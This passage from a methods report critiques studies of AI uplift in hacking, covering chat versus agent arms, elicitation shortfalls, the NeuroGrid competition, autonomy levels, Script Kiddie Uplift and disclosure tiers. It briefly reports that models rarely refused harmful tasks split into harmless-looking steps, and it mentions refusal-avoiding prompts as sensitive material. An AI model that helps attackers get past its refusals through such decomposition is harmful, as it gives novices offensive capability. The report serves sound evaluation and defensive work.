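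Agent-only runs help with the agent side of the formula, but the chat side has no equivalent. If an agent alone solves an exercise 60% of the time and participants using the same agent succeed 48% of the time, the participants would have done better to let the agent work alone, and the agent arm's shortfall is at least 12 points. If the agent alone succeeds only 35% of the time, the participants are helping, but the runs don't show how much more a skilled user would add.

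Whatever method a team uses, it should tune the tools on tasks that are separate from those used for the final results. The International Network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With 20 exercises, that might mean 2 for exploration, 14 for tuning and 4 for the study.

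Tuning on the study's exercises can make the shortfall negative. Suppose an agent arm would score 50% on new exercises but scores 60% in the study because an engineer fitted the scaffold to the study's exercises. Its shortfall is −10 points. If the true gap is 10 points and the chat arm is still 15 points short, the observed gap becomes 10 + 15 + 10, or 35 points. Under METR's guidelines, a much higher score on practice tasks than on test tasks is a warning sign of this problem. Practice can inflate people's scores in the same way, so participants should practise on exercises that don't share a solution with the ones in the study.

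Spending equal hours tuning the chat and agent arms is a sensible minimum, but using the same stopping rule for both comes closer to equalising their elicitation shortfalls. METR's rule was to fix every spurious failure, then continue until evaluators had dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones kept appearing. A team can apply this rule to both arms by reading failed chat sessions as closely as failed agent runs. For chat, the fixes might be a clearer system prompt or a one-page guide that tells participants to paste complete error messages.

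METR also suggested asking a second team to try to improve the results substantially. In an uplift study, one outside group could spend a week trying to improve the chat arm and another could do the same for the agent arm, both using practice exercises. If the chat group finds an easy improvement and the agent group doesn't, the original comparison favoured the agent. The International Network recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect, which would let reviewers see how much work went into each arm.

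When a team can't measure the shortfalls, it can report a range. Rearranging the formula gives:

*well-elicited gap = observed gap − chat shortfall + agent shortfall*

Suppose pilots suggest that, in the comparison with the observed 23-point gap, under-elicitation lowered the chat arm's score by 5 to 20 points and the agent arm's by 0 to 10.

| Assumption | Chat shortfall | Agent shortfall | Well-elicited gap |
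|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to the agent | 20 points | 0 points | 3 points |
| The earlier example | 15 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Most favourable to the agent | 5 points | 10 points | 28 points |

The team should choose these limits before seeing the main results. With 100 people per arm, the observed gap also has a margin of error of about 13 points, which widens the range of 3 to 28 points to roughly −10 to 41 points.

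It also helps to report how large an imbalance would eliminate the gap. Here the chat shortfall would have to exceed the agent shortfall by 23 points. If the agent arm had no shortfall, chat participants would have to be able to score 48% when using chat well. A result of 40% from 100 expert users would make that unlikely but wouldn't rule it out, because the confidence interval extends to 50%.

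## Checking a published comparison of chat and agent conditions

Readers of a published study usually can't measure its elicitation shortfalls, because that takes new participants. They can still work out what else differed between the arms and how much of the headline survives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the claimed effect. Write it as a difference between two conditions, for particular people and a particular outcome, and recalculate the main figures from the counts.
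2. List every component of each arm: the model, system prompt, scaffold, tools, permissions, context handling, budget, safeguards and the person's role. Add how people came to be in that arm, what training they had and how the researchers scored them.
3. Mark each component as matched, varied on purpose, varied by accident or unreported.
4. For each component that varied by accident or is unreported, decide which arm it probably favours.
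5. Restate the strongest claim that would still be true if every doubtful component had inflated the result.

In the first step, the baseline matters as much as the AI condition. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift relative to conventional tools, so measuring it requires a no-AI arm. According to a review on PREreview, the paper recommends testing people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. A study comparing chat with agents would need two versions of the people-with-AI condition, one with chat and one with an agent.

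In the third step, an unreported component can easily be mistaken for a matched one. For example, a statement that everyone had the same laptop does not cover the AI's network access. Even a setting reported as matched counts as matched only if logs or checks confirm that participants received it, which is the problem of intervention fidelity.

### NeuroGrid

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* is a March 2026 report for security executives by Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises. It compares teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Teams entered either without AI or with AI agents that worked through MCP with human oversight. The analysis covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge.

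| Result | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 73.3% | 46% |
| Solve rate among teams that solved at least one | 27% | 16% |
| Solve rate on very easy challenges | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Solve rate on easy challenges | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. This method stops popular challenges from dominating, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. If AI teams beat human-only teams by 60% to 40% on one challenge and by 5% to 1% on another, the ratios average 3.25, though the AI teams' combined solve rate is only 1.6 times as high. Multiplying the first two rows of the table suggests that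 the average AI team solved about 20% of the challenges and the average human-only team about 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

The ratio of the two solve rates can also rise while the percentage-point gap between them falls. From very easy to easy challenges, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.4 while the gap falls from 23.5 points to 14.2. Hack The Box found its highest average ratio, 3.89, on medium challenges, and recommends giving AI to mid-career staff first. But a ratio can be highest on challenges where AI adds few solves.

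One small error doesn't affect any of this: 87 of the 120 AI teams solved something, which is 72.5%, not 73.3%.

| Component | Mark | Probable effect on the AI teams' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges and time window | Matched | None |
| Access to an agent | Varied on purpose | The effect under study |
| Who entered each group | Varied by accident | Enlarges it |
| Chatbot use by human-only teams | Unreported | Would shrink it |
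| Models, scaffolds and permissions | Unreported | Unknown |
| Token budgets and number of agents | Unreported | Unknown |
| Team size | Unreported | Unknown |

Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled but describes no random assignment, and self-selection is the most serious problem. At the company's 2026 competition, 54 teams had agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that these included 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused those rankings. If strong teams were also the keenest to use agents at NeuroGrid, some of the agents' apparent advantage there came from their teams' skill. Having to set up an agent may also have kept casual entrants out of the agent group, whereas more than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved nothing.

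Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio falls to 1.69. This could mean that AI helps experts less, or that top teams in both groups are about equally committed. It could also be noise, because the top 5% of 120 AI teams is six teams. A comparison of the best teams is biased the other way, toward the human-only group, because that group had eight times as many chances to produce an exceptional team.

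The effect on speed is even less certain. Hack The Box compares median times across all solving teams and reports that AI teams were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. A few very slow solves could explain the difference, because they would raise the average but barely change the median. Like RAND's speed ratios, both figures exclude teams that never solved the challenge.

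The most useful extra condition would be a randomly chosen group of teams that had signed up with agents but competed without them. About 47 teams in each group would have been enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 46% and 73%, and 120 teams signed up with agents in NeuroGrid. Without that condition, NeuroGrid supports only the claim that teams choosing to enter with agents solved considerably more challenges than teams entering without AI. NeuroGrid had no chat arm, so it provides no evidence about whether agents help more than chatbots.

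### The study of autonomy levels

Xi and colleagues analysed a competition that comes closer to that question, because every team used AI. In the 2025 standard track, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. For each challenge, they could guide a model by hand (human-in-the-loop), let an agent work alone, or mix the two. Of the 75 registered teams, 38 took part and 22 solved at least one challenge with valid records.

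| Approach | Teams | Mean solves | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 2 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 9 | 5–9 |

The counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves by human-in-the-loop teams, which is 3.2 per team rather than the reported 2.7. The counts for the other two approaches match their reported means. If the total of 54 is right, the agent teams' lead is 2.3 solves per team instead of 2.8.

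All teams faced the same challenges and flag checks but chose their own models and tools. Claude models appeared in 57.9% of the human-in-the-loop teams' logs and GPT models in 36.8%, and some teams used several. Xi and colleagues give no such breakdown for the agent and hybrid teams in this track, so a reader can't tell which approach had the better models. Some human-in-the-loop teams also used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, coding tools that have their own agent modes, which makes the distinction between the approaches less clear.

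Several other differences probably favour the agents. Building an agent takes engineering skill, and the organisers offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised frameworks, which gave capable teams a reason to build them. Many people also seem to have used chat poorly. In 29 of 48 human-in-the-loop conversations, the person mostly asked the model for the answer, and these conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. This suggests that these users got much less out of the model than they could have, although some challenges may have needed only a short exchange. GPT-5.2 labelled the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked.

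The averages exclude the 16 participating teams that had no valid solve. If two of them had used autonomous agents, the agent average would drop from 5.5 to about 2.8. If most had worked by hand, the human-in-the-loop average would fall instead.

Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the result to autonomy, and plan to compare human-in-the-loop and agent runs within the same team. That is the right condition to add, provided each team uses the same model for both and works on comparable new challenges. At most, the current results show that all five teams using agents, alone or in a hybrid, solved at least five challenges, while most human-in-the-loop teams solved two or fewer.

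### Script Kiddie Uplift

A script kiddie is a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied whether models from mid-2025 could supply that code. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, each divided into steps. Participants worked either with AI-generated code or with the internet only.

Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outdo one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no difference.

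The evidence is suggestive but not strong. If the code made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which means that a result at least as extreme would occur less than once in 200 studies if there were no effect. The interval around 0.88 implies a p-value of roughly 0.03, so both results miss that threshold.

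Che and colleagues also found that, among people who worked in both settings, weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to top performers. Some of that could be regression to the mean. If the ranking used the internet-only scores, people who just had a bad session would look weak and then improve with or without the code.

The paper's subtitle refers to AI agents, but the human study had no agent arm. Participants given AI-generated code still had to do work that an agent would have done for them, such as running the code and acting on the results. Being given code isn't equivalent to having a chatbot either, since a chatbot can also explain an error.

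An agent would probably have helped more. Sperisen and colleagues point out that script kiddies once needed skilled programmers to prepare malicious code, while Claude Code can write and run it. But an agent's result could still fall below 0.88 steps, because an agent that receives the whole goal at once might refuse it. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused requests broken into harmless-looking steps, even when the same models recognised the danger in a separate test.

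A third group using the same model in an agent on the same eight tasks would show how much the agent contributes beyond the code. Without that group, the study supports the narrower conclusion that, on these tasks, AI-generated code probably took novices about one step further than the internet alone.

### What a report should disclose

Many of the components these studies leave unreported would fit in a sentence or a table row. Two frameworks cover much of what a reader needs. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI's effects on people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria for AI developers' tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

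| Item | What to disclose for each arm | Kelly and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, settings, dates of use and any substitute model that answered | Version and settings | Version, and whether it is the released one |
| Scaffold | Name, version and changes, for chat software too | No guideline | Description, but a name is enough for open-source software |
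| Prompts | System prompts and task instructions | Yes | Yes, with examples where possible |
| Permission table | What the AI could do and who had to approve it | No guideline | Tools and environment, but not approvals |
| Budgets and stopping rules | Limits on time, tokens, money and attempts, and what ended a run | Rules for halting the study, but no AI budget | Time and token limits, but not stopping rules |
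| Refusals | People affected, number of refusals and time lost | No guideline | Extent of refusals |
| Participant training | Hours, materials and earlier AI experience | Instructions and earlier experience | Provisional advice only |
| Deviations and failed runs | Changes of plan, crashes, repeats and exclusions | Yes for participants, but not agent runs | Number of runs and changes to a published test |

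The gaps reflect what each framework is for. Kelly and colleagues designed theirs mainly to compare people with and without AI. Their stopping rules cover when to pause enrolment or end data collection, not when an agent gives up. They also recommend identical interfaces in every condition apart from the AI assistance. This works for measuring a model's effect, but a study comparing chat with agents would have nothing to compare if it followed the advice literally. Such a study should keep everything else about the two interfaces the same, such as the task page and the flag checker. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomous systems may change how people work with AI in ways their framework can't anticipate.

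STREAM covers the software around the model in more detail, but McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and caution that it isn't sufficient for uplift studies. An appendix on uplift studies recommends disclosing the models, safeguards, scaffolding, tools and training that participants had. STREAM grades only how well a study is reported, so a badly designed study could get full marks.

A team that follows both frameworks would still have to report the scaffold version, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues urge, along with approval settings, agent stopping rules and failed runs. Failed runs are easy to leave out, and omitting them can change the result. Suppose 60 people use an agent, 30 find the flag and 10 others lose their session to a crash. The success rate is 50% if the researchers count everyone and 60% if they drop the crashed sessions. Dropping them might be defensible if the study's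 own server failed, but not if the agent product did. Readers can judge that decision only if the paper reports how many sessions crashed and why.

### When disclosure could help attackers

Publishing a study's working scaffold, prompts that avoid refusals and transcripts of successful attacks would give a novice much of the uplift the study was measuring. Publishing solutions to the challenges would also spoil them for later studies.

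Little of the disclosure list carries this risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from a permission table, a count of refusals or the length of a training session. For the rest, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then provides a statement for publication. A hacking uplift study could extend this to three tiers:

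| Who gets access | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Model and dates, scaffold name and version, permissions, budgets, stopping rules, training, counts of refusals and failed runs, and prompts with sensitive parts removed |
| Vetted researchers | Full prompts, scaffold code and anonymised logs |
| An independent reviewer | Methods of avoiding safeguards, transcripts of working attacks and details of unpatched flaws |

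Tiers don't remove every risk. The finding that a cheap agent can complete an attack may attract attackers, even if the researchers reveal little about the method. But withholding the finding would leave defenders less prepared.

Confidential release also requires readers to trust the reviewer. Kelly and colleagues argue that the strength of a study's claims should depend on how far other people can check them. They rank independent verification above disclosure and sharing, and treat repeat analyses and new experiments as the strongest support. A single confidential reviewer can provide verification, but other teams can't repeat the study without seeing the materials.

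The reviewer's statement is most useful if it settles specific doubts about the comparison. For example, it could confirm that the agent's prompt contained no security advice that chat participants lacked, that the logs record the same model answering in both arms, and that the published count of failed runs is complete. Readers learn very little from a general statement such as "The elicitation was rigorous."
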